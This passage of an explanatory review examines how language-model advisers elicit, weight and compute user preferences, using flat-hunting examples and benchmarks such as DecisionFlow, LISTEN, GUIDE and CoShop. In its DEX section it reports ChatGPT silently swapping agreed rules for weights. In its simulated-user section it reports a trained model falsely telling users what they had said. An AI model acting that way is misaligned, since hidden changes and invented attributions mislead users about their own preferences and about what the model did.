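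3. Software draws possible futures from those probabilities and pairs them with the fruits. The model ranks batches of these pairs by how well they serve the farmer's goal, and a Bradley–Terry model turns the rankings into utilities.
4. A program averages each fruit's utility over the possible futures and picks the fruit with the highest average.

The model therefore supplies all the judgments, and a program does the final calculation. In the best runs, which used GPT-4, the method chose the most profitable fruit in 73 per cent of problems and the best-performing share in 64 per cent. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, was right on 33 per cent of the fruit problems and 35 per cent of the share problems when asked directly. Random guessing would have been right about 30 per cent of the time.

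The 120 problems in each test are far from independent, because they are every possible selection of two or more items from the same seven fruits or shares, judged on one year's harvest or one month's prices. Someone who knew only which two fruits would do best, and in what order, could answer 94 of the 120 correctly. The goal is also the same for everyone, since the farmer wants the most revenue. The test therefore measures forecasting and consistent calculation, and doesn't include differences like the one between Ruth and Daniel.

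*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran the same problems on a newer model and added its own method, which prompts the model to list attributes, weight them, drop the minor ones, write a scoring formula and apply it.

| Share of problems answered correctly | Fruit, GPT-4 | Shares, GPT-4 | Fruit, GPT-4o | Shares, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 27.5% | 27.5% | 50.8% | 26.7% |
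| Step-by-step reasoning | 38.3% | 23.3% | 56.7% | 24.2% |
| DeLLMa, using full rankings | 70.0% | 61.7% | 27.5% | 34.2% |
| DecisionFlow | 74.5% | 65.6% | 76.7% | 64.7% |

DeLLMa's large advantage on the fruit problems disappeared with GPT-4o, which did better when it answered directly. A gain on one model is therefore weak evidence that a structured method will help the next one.

Chen and colleagues' triage results are more directly relevant to personal fit. GPT-4o was strongly biased towards the "high" option on most values. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, it was right 87 per cent of the time when the target matched that bias and 47 per cent when the target opposed it. DecisionFlow raised these figures to 90.5 and 68 per cent, so most of the improvement was on targets that opposed the bias. If that carries over to advice, structure would help most when a user's priorities differ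 from the model's defaults.

Three annotators checked 80 of DecisionFlow's decisions step by step and found that the model made the most mistakes in scoring and filtering. In one case it correctly scored the first strategy at 1.26 and the second at 1.17 but then recommended the second, a mistake that a program choosing the larger number would avoid.

*UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) leaves every step to the model but writes the goal as a formula. In the prompt, Marom defines each objective as a variable and instructs the model to generate candidate answers, estimate every variable for each candidate, calculate the formula's value and return the candidate with the highest value. Marom tested this on film recommendations for 20 people who were in the mood for comedy and romance. For each person, the model received 100 films the person had rated and chose ten from the next 50 the person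 had watched. The formula multiplied a film's expected rating by the probabilities that it was a comedy and that it was a romance. A recommendation counted as correct only if the film belonged to both genres and the person had given it at least four stars out of five.

| Correct films out of ten | Ordinary request | Forceful request | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
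| GPT-5.4 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

The forceful request to suggest nothing outside the two genres noticeably helped only Gemini. The formula helped all three models by about half a film or more. Some people could not get ten correct films, because as few as five of the 50 suited them.

Marom attributes the gain to the precision of mathematics, but a simpler explanation is that the formula removed an ambiguity. "Comedy and romance movies" can mean films of either genre, including pure comedies. Multiplying the probabilities makes it clear that a film has to be both. Marom did not test a plain sentence asking for films that are both comedies and romances, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain required a formula.

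The formula also contained no tradeoff of the kind that separates Ruth from Daniel. Weighting a factor by a constant changes every film's score in the same proportion, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Marom's framework does allow weighted sums, and it includes a test for when to use them. The designer asks whether an option that fails completely on one condition but does well on all the others is still worth considering. If not, the condition is a gate, and its score multiplies the rest, so failing it brings the total to zero. Otherwise, the condition adds to the score. Daniel's 1,400 limit on rent is not a gate, since he would still consider an otherwise perfect flat at 1,500.

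### Leaving the choice to a formula

None of these experiments separates the effect of listing attributes from the effect of taking the final choice away from the model. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer. One of its datasets contains pairs of chatbot answers that people had rated on five attributes, including correctness and verbosity. A target specifies the desired level of each attribute, and the task is to pick the answer closest to it. In one design, the prompt describes the target and the model picks an answer. In the other, the model scores both answers on each attribute without being given the target, and a formula picks the answer whose scores are closest to the target.

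With Llama 3.3 70B, the formula design was right 68.4 per cent of the time and the prompt design 57.2 per cent, against 50 per cent for chance. On a second dataset, about moral values, the figures were 58.9 and 54.8 per cent. In tests with smaller models, the prompt design did worse as the target included more attributes, and with all five attributes of the first dataset it was no better than chance. It also had trouble with targets with low levels of every attribute, because the models tended to choose the more helpful or more moral answer regardless of the target, a bias the formula does not have.

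The formula design also showed the model five scored examples, which complicates the comparison. Removing them lowered smaller models' performance by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points, while adding examples to the prompt design brought no clear benefit, so the examples explain only part of the difference.

Separating the two jobs also saves work, because once the model has scored a set of options, a program can rank them for any number of users. But the formula that Adams and colleagues used would work badly for renters. It counts every attribute equally and measures distance from a target, so for someone whose target rent is 1,200, a flat at 1,100 would be no better than one at 1,300.

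Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, compared weighted sums with a method that uses no formula. For each task, a person with experience of it described their preferences in ordinary language, then ranked some of the options by hand. The tasks were choosing a flight on each of three routes (216 to 903 options per route), a pair of headphones from 77, and a university exam timetable from nearly 5,000.

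In LISTEN-U, the model turns the description into a weight for each numerical attribute, and a program scores every option to find the winner. The model then sees the winner's full details, including those the formula leaves out, such as the brand of a pair of headphones, and revises the weights. This cycle repeats up to 25 times. In LISTEN-T, the model picks its favourite from each of several random batches, then chooses among those favourites in a final round. LISTEN-T uses no explicit weights, so it can follow preferences that no weighted sum would represent.

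Suppose a renter is choosing among three flats. The first costs 1,000 and is 60 minutes away, the second costs 2,000 and is 10 minutes away, and the third costs 1,600 and is 40 minutes away. A renter who dislikes extremes might well take the third. On the usual scales it scores 0.4 on both attributes, so its total score is 0.4 at any weights, while at least one of the other two always has a total of 0.5 or more. LISTEN-U could therefore never recommend the third flat with sensible weights, but a model comparing the three directly could.

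Jovine and colleagues use *concordance* to measure how well a task suits a weighted sum. Concordance is the share of 1,000 random sets of weights for which the top-scoring option is also the person's first choice. Concordance was 0.33 for one flight task, 0.23 for headphones, and between 0.001 and 0.005 for the other two flight tasks and the exams.

As expected, LISTEN-U did very well on the two tasks with high concordance. LISTEN-T was more dependable and beat random choice and an equal-weights formula on every task. The clearest test of concordance used a stricter version of the headphone request, with a firm budget and required features. Concordance fell from 0.23 to 0.05, and LISTEN-U's choices got much worse, but LISTEN-T's did not.

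The exam timetables don't fit this pattern. They had the lowest concordance of all, yet LISTEN-U eventually found better timetables than any other method. Jovine and colleagues credit the repeated revisions. The concordance measure may also be part of the reason, since it depends on the number of options as well as the shape of the preference. Random weights will rarely select any particular timetable out of 5,000. A concordance of 0.001 means that one set of weights in 1,000 selected the person's favourite, which proves that some weighted sum can select it, although its weights might have the wrong signs. Low concordance therefore means that the right weights are hard to find by chance, which is not how a model that understands the request chooses them.

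The exam result is also weak evidence about personal preferences. When Jovine and colleagues removed the person's description and left only the definitions of the attributes, performance on the exams hardly changed, because almost anyone would want fewer clashes. The description made a substantial difference on the headphones, especially to LISTEN-U. Each task also used only one person's ranking as the ground truth.

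LISTEN-U's calculations are exact, but its weights come from a language model. Ford and colleagues found in an audit that such numbers can contradict one another, and they list LISTEN among the systems that turn a model's judgments into rankings.

### Turning requests into code

A request such as "not before I've dropped the children at school" has no obvious weight. In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) built MeetMate, a meeting scheduler in which a language model translates each request into a short piece of Python code that checks whether a proposed time satisfies it. The model also ranks the requests by priority, placing something the user says they "need" above something they would like "if possible". A program then runs every check on every available time and returns the times with the best scores.

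Lawless and colleagues had 64 employees of a technology company keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled, to find out what kinds of preferences the system would have to handle. Just over half of the preferences concerned the time or day. Others depended on facts that were not in any work calendar, such as when someone collects a child. The researchers then used these preferences to test the translation, judging it against code written by software developers.

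With GPT-4, 97 per cent of the generated code could run. Of the meeting times that the working code accepted, 96 per cent satisfied the request, and it accepted 94 per cent of all the times that did. The model was worse at recognising requests that it could not handle, such as one for a free conference room when it had no data on rooms, and classified about 80 per cent of requests correctly. That is a serious weakness for an adviser. If Daniel asks for a quiet flat and the listings contain no information about noise, the adviser should tell him so instead of substituting some other attribute for quiet.

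MeetMate's order of priority is also less informative than a set of weights. The program always satisfies a higher request before a lower one, however many lower requests it has to give up. If an adviser worked like this and put "rent under 1,400" above "commute under 30 minutes", it would recommend flat A to Daniel no matter how much he would pay for the shorter journey. A strict order is reasonable for a meeting that a manager must attend, but not for two attributes that a person is willing to trade off against each other.

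In 2025, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič tried the opposite arrangement in *Utilizing Large Language Models for Supporting Multi-Criteria Decision Modelling Method DEX*, letting chatbots carry out a formal method from start to finish. DEX (Decision EXpert) replaces numerical weights with verbal levels and tables of rules. In a table that ChatGPT wrote for buying an electric car, a price above €33,000 makes the purchase cost "high" whatever the registration fee, but the fee can matter for cheaper cars. Tables like this can represent interactions that a weighted sum cannot, such as a shorter commute mattering more to Daniel if the flat is noisy.

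ChatGPT and DeepSeek were very good at the first stage, producing within about a minute organised lists of criteria that Bohanec and colleagues think could save an analyst days or weeks. They were also good at collecting data on actual cars, but they had trouble sticking to the model they had built. ChatGPT's explanation of its ranking of five cars showed that it had replaced some of the agreed rules with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 without mentioning the change. In another session it added up six weighted scores to 3.15 instead of 3.2.

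The chatbots also filled in the rule tables with typical preferences drawn from their training, a problem that better memory would not fix. Unless the buyer checked each table, the advice suited an average buyer. These were exploratory sessions on invented decisions, so they show what kinds of error occur but not how often. Bohanec and colleagues recommend specialised software for the full process, and the later journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, proposes starting a model in the chatbot and finishing it in DEX's own program.

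### Correct arithmetic on the wrong weights

Moving the calculation into a program would have prevented ChatGPT's wrong total and DecisionFlow's choice of the lower score, but it doesn't prevent errors made before the calculation starts. Suppose Daniel writes, "Rent worries me more than the journey, but I'd pay 600 more to get home in 20 minutes instead of 50." His second clause implies equal weights. A model that relies too heavily on the first clause might record weights of 0.7 for rent and 0.3 for the commute.

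| | Rent weight used | Flat A | Flat B | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights and correct sum | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | B |
| Correct weights, but the model adds up flat B wrongly | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | A |
| Wrong weights and correct sum | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.59 | A |

An outside program fixes the problem in the second row but not the one in the third. It also makes the third-row problem harder to notice, because it returns the same answer every time and can show a correct calculation to support it. A model that read Daniel's sentence and chose directly might have done better, since the sentence makes clear that he would pay twice the difference in rent.

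LISTEN-U's revision step offers a partial remedy by showing the model the winning option alongside the original description, but it doesn't show the other options. If the model is shown only flat A, with its low rent and long commute, it may find nothing to correct in the weights of someone who worries about rent. If it were also shown flat B, it could compare the 300 difference in rent with the 600 that Daniel offered.

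The adviser can also check the weights with Daniel, provided it translates them back into his own terms. On the scales used here, "rent 0.7, commute 0.3" means that he would pay at most 257 a month more for the shorter journey. Daniel has just said 600, so he would see that the adviser had misunderstood him. He is unlikely to object to the weights alone, because they look like a fair summary of someone who worries more about rent.

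## Tests with simulated users

The experiments on prompts and formulas mostly gave the model the user's preferences at the start. To test how well an adviser asks about preferences, researchers use simulated users, whose true weights they know.

The experimenter chooses a hidden utility function, such as Daniel's weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and tells a language model to play Daniel without revealing the numbers. The adviser sees only what the simulated Daniel writes. After a set number of questions and replies, the adviser recommends a flat, and the experimenter calculates the regret from the hidden weights. In other tests, the experimenter counts how often the adviser finds the best option, or has a second language model grade how well an answer suits the user.

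The length of the conversation matters as well as the result. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) presents a benchmark that scores whole conversations. Models with similar success rates differed considerably in how many unnecessary questions they asked and how well they judged when to stop.

### Five investors with hidden weights

The evaluation of *GUIDE*, the Bayesian system that combines paired choices with free text, used five simulated investors. They included an aggressive young saver, a retiree who wanted stable income and someone who cared about sustainability. Each investor's hidden utility was a weighted sum of portfolio features. Claude Sonnet 5 played all five and expressed their weights as ordinary remarks. Each adviser had 50 conversations of 15 turns with each investor and had to recommend one of the same 75 portfolios, which a language model had generated from public data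 on Fidelity's and Vanguard's model portfolios.

The table gives the mean regret across all five investors. OPEN is the earlier system that *GUIDE* builds on. PEBOL, another Bayesian system, asks yes-or-no questions and estimates how good each portfolio is without weighting attributes.

| After turn | OPEN | PEBOL | *GUIDE*, paired choices only | *GUIDE*, all question types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
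| 1 | 0.678 | 0.651 | 0.279 | 0.278 |
| 5 | 0.560 | 0.461 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| 8 | 0.519 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 15 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.027 | 0.081 |

*GUIDE* did much better than the two earlier systems, but the comparison favoured it in two ways. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model than the GPT-5.4-mini used for OPEN and PEBOL. The investors' utilities were also weighted sums of measured portfolio features, and *GUIDE* builds its attributes from those same features. OPEN uses ten yes-or-no features that a language model generates, so it might have been unable to represent an investor's preferences however many questions it asked.

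The paper attributes part of *GUIDE*'s head start to its priors, which come from survey data. But starting regret was 0.444 with the priors and no opening phase to discover attributes, and 0.442 with neither. It fell to 0.279 only when the system also began by finding out which attributes the investor cared about. As with the Denver police bullets, much of the gain seems to have come from identifying the right attributes.

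Most people who wanted advice would ask an ordinary chatbot rather than OPEN or PEBOL, so GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 also interviewed the investors directly, using either only open-ended questions or only paired choices. *GUIDE*'s advantage here was much smaller. It reached its lowest regret sooner than the plain models for the young saver and the retiree, but was only competitive for the other three investors. The paper plots a curve for each investor and gives no average. Of *GUIDE*'s tests, this one comes closest to comparing structured elicitation with free-form dialogue, and it suggests that structure saves some investors a few questions.

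*GUIDE*'s regret more than doubled between turn 5 and turn 15, while the version limited to paired choices kept nearly all of its gains. The paper attributes this to competition between question types. Late in a conversation, a question type the system hasn't used recently can look informative but worsen an estimate that was already good. The system's rules may also have contributed. Since the hidden utilities were weighted sums, a remark the system mistook for a firm limit could have excluded a portfolio the investor would have rated highly.

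The paper's efficiency measure doesn't reflect this rise because it counts the regret removed per turn only up to each method's best turn. In normal use, *GUIDE* would stop once its ranking had settled, but the experiment ran every conversation for the full 15 turns.

### Is asking better than guessing?

All of the investors' advisers asked questions, so that experiment can't show whether asking helps. Li and colleagues tested this in *PrefDisco*, using hidden preferences about how a user wants something explained. They took problems from ten existing tests, ranging from mathematics to social reasoning, and paired each problem with ten invented users, for 10,000 combinations. Each of 21 models answered under three conditions: with the problem alone, after a chance to question the user for up to five turns, and with the user's full preferences in the prompt. A score of 0 means the answer given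 after the chance to ask questions fit the user no better than the answer given with the problem alone. A score of 100 means it fit as well as the answer given with the full preferences.

The score was negative in 61 of the 210 pairings of a model with a test (29 per cent), meaning the generic answer would have served the user better. The highest score was 40, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, and the lowest was −50, for o3 on logical reasoning.

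One reason is that the models asked few questions. On average they used fewer than 1.5 of their five turns, and asking more questions was associated with a better fit (a correlation of 0.45). But when Li and colleagues made the models ask two, four or eight questions, the fit improved on social problems and got worse on mathematics and science problems.

Adapting to the user also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2 per cent of the problems with no information about the user, 61.8 per cent with the preferences in the prompt and 60.1 per cent after asking. Two thirds of the loss therefore came from having to satisfy the preferences rather than from the conversation.

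These results apply only indirectly to a choice between flats, because the preferences are about style. The invented preferences are also questionable, because a language model decided which attributes were relevant to each user and problem, and its decisions matched the majority view of three human annotators only 61.5 per cent of the time. Guessing would have matched about half the time.

Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, used four of the same tests but modeled preferences with a separate program rather than the language model. The program uses the complete profiles of other simulated users to learn which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user about five of 15 attributes and predicts the rest. If a user rejects a conversational tone, for example, the program infers that they may want formal definitions and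 asks about those next. GPT-4.1 writes the final answer from the predicted profile.

The table uses a similar scale, where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer based on the user's full profile.

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, prompted to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| The same model, trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
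| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| Bayesian program, five questions | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Averaged over the four tests, the Bayesian program scored 80.8 and the trained language model 68.5. A baseline that asked no questions and assumed every user had average preferences scored 75.5. The Bayesian program's five questions added only about five points to that score, so most of its apparent personal fit came from a good guess about users in general. The trained model scored below the baseline on three of the four tests. On mathematics, it asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

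The prompted model's low scores are weak evidence against free-form questioning, because it was small (Llama 3.1 8B) and had no data about other users.

Choosing the questions carefully made little difference. Random questions scored within 0.01 points of the best strategy on a five-point scale, though careful selection reached the same fit with about one question fewer. What the program inferred from an answer mattered much more than which question it asked. However, language models wrote all the profiles, so the program may have learned stereotypes about which preferences go together. For example, it may have learned that people who dislike jokes in an explanation also dislike stories, which may not be true of real people.

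### Vague and precise users

A person may know what they want and still describe it badly. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026) tested how much this matters in *Let's Have a Conversation*, using the problem of setting start times for ten schools in San Francisco. Each school can start at one of three times, which gives 59,049 possible schedules. The 436 simulated stakeholders were parents, principals, administrators and transport coordinators. Each cared about one school's start time and wanted the number of pupils starting at once and the average change from current times to stay below certain limits. Half made vague remarks such as "mornings are hard for families", and half gave specific targets.

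The stakeholders saw only a chat, but the adviser, which ran on GPT-4.1, used an explicit optimization model. The adviser could change the weights of two objectives, set limits and fix a school's start time, and a solver then found the best schedule. The table shows how often stakeholders got a schedule that was as good as possible for them.

| Stakeholders | One exchange | One exchange, told to share everything | Full conversation |
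|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 15.6% | 19.3% | 56.9% |
| Precise | 17.9% | 33.5% | 73.4% |
| All | 16.7% | 26.3% | 65.1% |

The model playing each stakeholder had the complete utility function in its prompt from the beginning, so it is doubtful that conversation helped because stakeholders discovered their preferences, as Drossman and colleagues suggest. The model also had a tool for checking whether a proposed schedule was the best possible. The conversation ended as soon as the adviser proposed such a schedule. If it never did, the best schedule it had proposed at any point counted. A conversation of six or seven turns therefore gave the adviser several attempts and an error-free check on them, compared with one attempt in a single exchange.

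More detailed feedback greatly helped vague stakeholders. For half of the stakeholders, the tool reported only whether the schedule was the best possible, and for the others it also listed which of their goals the schedule met. Vague stakeholders succeeded 44.0 per cent of the time with the simple report and 69.7 per cent with the detailed one, almost matching the 70.6 per cent for precise stakeholders with the simple report. Being able to identify what was wrong with a concrete proposal made up for a vague description. An adviser could therefore show Daniel a flat early on and ask him what he dislikes about it.

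The same study compared this adviser with a plain chatbot, which succeeded 31.4 per cent of the time. The chatbot started without any information about the schools, so most of the 34-point difference had little to do with how the adviser represented preferences. Describing the problem in the prompt and handling some of the solver's work automatically raised success to 50.2 per cent. Presenting the solver's results as a readable schedule raised it to 54.8 per cent. Replacing free-form code with the fixed tools added the last ten points. In one conversation, an adviser that wrote its own code dropped the rule that every school must have a start time, and the principal had no way to notice.

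With GPT-5, the plain chatbot reached 44.7 per cent and the structured adviser reached 63.3 per cent, so the difference shrank to about 19 points. It may be even smaller with current models.

### Users who must learn before they can answer

The investors and school principals in these tests already had a preference about every attribute that mattered to them. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) drops this assumption. Its model of the user, CoPref, borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature. The examples for a flat are illustrative.

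| Kind of feature | Example for a flat | What lets the user form a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Monthly rent | A question is enough |
| Experience | An open-plan kitchen | Seeing examples |
| Credence | The type of insulation | An explanation |

The simulated user starts with preferences about only a few features and forms more when the adviser mentions a new feature in a way that works for that user. Asking about insulation, for example, achieves nothing if the user doesn't know what difference it makes.

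Saracay and colleagues built a shopping benchmark, CoShop, around this model. It has 100 simulated users each for clothes, films and books, based on real people's purchases and ratings. The target is the last item the person bought or rated highly, from a catalogue of 26,000 to 40,000 items. The adviser has up to five turns of conversation, then searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one, considering only the features they have formed preferences about, and the adviser succeeds only if that item is the target.

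The highest success rate among the five models was 56 per cent, which GPT-5.2 reached for clothes. The best results for films (46 per cent) and books (20 per cent) both came from GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3 per cent of the time when it had the user's full preferences but succeeded only 27.6 per cent of the time when it had to talk to the user, so searching was not the main obstacle. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0 per cent when a question was enough for every feature and 27.7 per cent when some features needed examples or explanations.

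The models asked many questions and showed examples, but none explained an unfamiliar feature unless the user asked, even though their instructions summarised the three kinds of feature. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already made clear. When the models showed an item, they tended to describe it by repeating the features the user had mentioned instead of pointing out new ones. Replacing these descriptions with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success from 36 to 46 per cent.

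Saracay and colleagues tested the idea behind CoPref with 25 people, who answered questions about ten features of a sweater. Nobody could answer all ten without help. People stated a preference in 85 per cent of cases after asking for examples and in 75 per cent after asking for an explanation. Gender was the only feature that everyone treated the same way, so the adviser can't know in advance which features a person will need help with.

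This is a serious problem for a fixed questionnaire designed as if a question were always enough. Daniel may skip a question about how much more rent he would pay for better insulation, or make up a figure. An additive model would then treat that figure as just as reliable as the 600 he would pay for a shorter journey. Solving this doesn't require open conversation. The sweater study itself used a fixed questionnaire, in which people could choose "show me examples" or "show me an explanation" instead of answering. Other structured methods can offer the same choices, as long as someone has prepared the examples and explanations.

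CoShop is also artificial in some ways. It classifies product features by how often each person's past purchases included them, which leads to some strange results, such as every reader needing an explanation before having a preference about a book's author. The language model that interprets the adviser's messages identified the features in the adviser's questions correctly only 74 per cent of the time, so users may sometimes not have learned about a feature the adviser raised.

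CoPref also leaves out the most troubling part of constructed preferences, which is that the way a question is put can change the answer, as it did in the laboratory. In CoPref, the target item determines in advance which preference the user will form about each feature, so an explanation can reveal a preference but never distort it. A salesman who showed Daniel only expensive flats might change how much Daniel was willing to pay, but a CoPref user's preferences could not be changed in this way.

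### How simulated users differ from people

Testing with simulated users whose hidden utility is linear favours an adviser that assumes linear utility. Daniel's preferences are not linear if a minute saved is worth 20 a month to him in a noisy flat but only 8 in a quiet one. An adviser with a single price per minute might settle on 14 and recommend flat B whether the flats are noisy or quiet, which costs him 60 a month if both are quiet. Asking more questions will not fix that error unless the adviser changes its model, and a test with linear users would never reveal it.

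Drossman and colleagues partly avoided this problem because their stakeholders had limits, while the adviser's basic model used smooth tradeoffs. But one of the adviser's tools imposed the same kind of limits. A harder test would use preferences that the adviser's designer had not anticipated.

Simulated users are also easier for an agent to deal with than people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models were too cooperative, gave complete information too early and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, the simulated customers tended to adjust quietly where people would object. As a result, the agent succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. On an index of how closely simulated users resembled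 real ones, the best model scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably more realistic.

The model that plays the user can affect the results almost as much as the adviser's design. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), switching the simulated customer from one version of Claude Sonnet to another changed the same agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points, close to the ten points that fixed tools added in the school study. Success rates with simulated users also differed from those with American participants by an average of 15.1 points across levels of task difficulty. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), researchers who trained user models on real conversations found that assistants scored substantially worse with more realistic simulated users.

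An adviser trained on simulated users can learn bad habits that those users don't object to. Bose and colleagues trained one version of their language model with a cooperative simulated user. The model began its questions with false claims about what the user had said, such as "You also mentioned you prefer auditory repetition". The simulated user answered without objecting, so the training didn't discourage the habit. A real person would probably be annoyed, or might start to believe that they had expressed the preference.

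In the standard design, the simulated user also doesn't get tired, misread a question or change its mind. *GUIDE*'s simulated investors answered the fifteenth question as readily as the first, whereas people who dropped out of the heart transplantation study did so after about eight. The design therefore favours long interviews, and it may favour complicated tradeoff questions over simple choices. Experimenters could add some of these weaknesses, for example by making simulated users quit after eight questions or give different weights when the question format changes. They would still need data from people to decide how common each weakness should be.

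Zhou and colleagues' participants were also playing customers whose goals the researchers had written, so their behaviour shows how people talk to an agent but not how well they can describe their own preferences.

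## Experiments that predict people's own choices

Held-out accuracy can show how well people convey their own preferences, even when nobody knows the true weights behind those preferences. Researchers collect the preferences in more than one form, such as choices, ratings and written reasons, and test which form best predicts each person's later choices.

### Thirteen choices or a written prompt

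In their lottery experiment, Ellis and Huang gave one AI agent a person's 13 choices and another the person's written prompt, then tested both on 13 new choices. The 267 American adults in their analysis could review their earlier choices while writing the prompt, and had to spend at least a minute on it. They made the new choices without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the agents. A random draw decided whether their bonus came from their own choices or an agent's, which gave them a reason to write a good prompt.

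The agent was Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often its predictions matched the new choices, depending on what it knew about the person.

| Information about the person | Match rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Choices on two easy questions | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |
| All 13 choices, used by a standard economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

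The gap between 71 and 74 per cent is statistically reliable (p < 0.001) but small, at less than half a question out of 13. It looks larger against the baseline of 65 per cent, which an agent scored knowing nothing about the person, because the prompt added 6 points to that and the choices added 9. No question appeared twice in exactly the same form, so the experiment can't show how consistent people were, or how much better than 74 per cent any method could have done.

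Two choices from the harder questions were enough to match the prompt, but two from the easy questions were not, because one lottery in an easy pair is plainly better and nearly everyone picks it.

Claude's prompts are the best evidence that the problem was putting preferences into words. Claude saw the same choices and instructions as the person, and an agent using Claude's description did about as well as one using the choices. The information can therefore be put into words that an agent can act on. People's own prompts left much of it out, averaging 239 characters against 1,546 for Claude's. People focused on the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning, while Claude discussed expected value.

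When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, it matched 74 per cent of choices using Claude's prompts but only 71 per cent using prompts it had written itself. The descriptions in Claude's prompts worked better for both models, which suggests that they don't simply suit Claude. GPT-5.4 evidently had difficulty writing good descriptions too.

People may have been able to write better prompts. The gap between the two agents was smaller for people who were more patient or more comfortable with AI, so part of it may reflect how much effort people were willing to make. The 71 per cent score is also for one-off written instructions, without follow-up questions, and a conversation might have done better. A conversation can also include choices, as when an adviser asks, "Would you take a certain $30 over an 80 per cent chance of $40?"

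Some preferences are also harder to describe than others. A person might take a certain prize over an 80 per cent chance of a larger one, yet take a 20 per cent chance of the larger prize over a 25 per cent chance of the smaller. Expected utility theory doesn't allow this, because the second pair is the first with both chances divided by four. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such patterns in each person's first 13 choices. For people with none, prompts and choices predicted about equally well. Each additional pattern lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for the prompt and 2.6 for the choices. Someone whose caution depends on whether a prize is certain may never have noticed this, though it still affects their choices. Similarly, Daniel might pay less for a short commute when a flat is quiet, but not think to mention it.

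The agent based on choices predicted better for 46 per cent of people and the agent based on the prompt for 28 per cent, with ties for the rest. With only 13 test questions, one lucky match can decide which agent comes out ahead, so this split probably exaggerates how much people differ. Each person also had to pick one of the two agents to act for them. Leaving out ties, 56 per cent picked the one that did better, which is not reliably more than half. This is less surprising given that people could hardly have foreseen which agent would win by a single question. Most had picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, but they greatly overestimated the difference.

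A real adviser will often have both kinds of information. The two Claude agents disagreed on a quarter of the questions. The agent with the choices was three points more accurate overall, so it was right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements, and the agent with the prompt was right in the other 11. When Claude had both, it followed the prompt 67 per cent of the time, favouring the slightly less reliable source. GPT-5.4 followed the prompt 49 per cent of the time.

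### From lotteries to everyday choices

Lotteries suit a method that learns from choices. The economic model in the table describes each person's attitude to risk with a single number, plus an allowance for error, and 13 choices can largely determine that number. Real flats differ in more attributes, so 13 choices would leave more of the weights uncertain, while a short sentence such as "no stairs" could rule out half the list. Renters also have more practice in talking about rent and journeys than most people have in describing their attitude to gambles. The new lotteries were also mostly slight variations on the old ones. Ruth's past choices between flats would be less useful to an adviser helping her choose between jobs.

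These points suggest that the advantage of choices could shrink or disappear in everyday decisions. But with more attributes, people also have more to leave out of a description, which could increase that advantage.

A study of an everyday task found a pattern similar to the one in the lottery experiments. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) had 50 people make 750 comparisons between situations in which they might want help with drafting. The effort that the writing required best predicted their choices, and urgency did not predict them. Yet when asked what mattered, the participants ranked urgency first. Systems built on the stated preferences were right 57.7 per cent of the time, worse than naive baselines, while systems built on behaviour were right 61.3 per cent.

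The stated preferences in this study came from fixed questions rather than free writing, so a fixed format alone doesn't solve the problem. But an importance ranking ignores the range of each attribute, so we can't infer much from Lai and colleagues' result about weights from a tradeoff question.

### Six outcomes of a transplant system

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, used their two-stage method for choosing questions to learn what 26 people want from the American system for allocating donor hearts. Participants compared pairs of results for the whole system, described by six outcomes:

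- years of life gained per donor heart
- the share of patients without a transplant who survive their first year on the waiting list
- the share of patients who get a heart within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from poor communities
- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance that hearts travel.

In one pair, the second option gained 0.7 more years of life per heart and avoided 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but 55 fewer patients from poor communities received a transplant.

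After about 40 such comparisons, the method had six weights for each person. The researchers then asked each person ten more questions, chosen at random, and checked whether the weighted sum predicted the answers. It correctly predicted 197 of 260 (75.8 per cent). Twelve answers were "too close to call", which the model could match only by giving both options exactly the same score. Without those, accuracy was 80 per cent.

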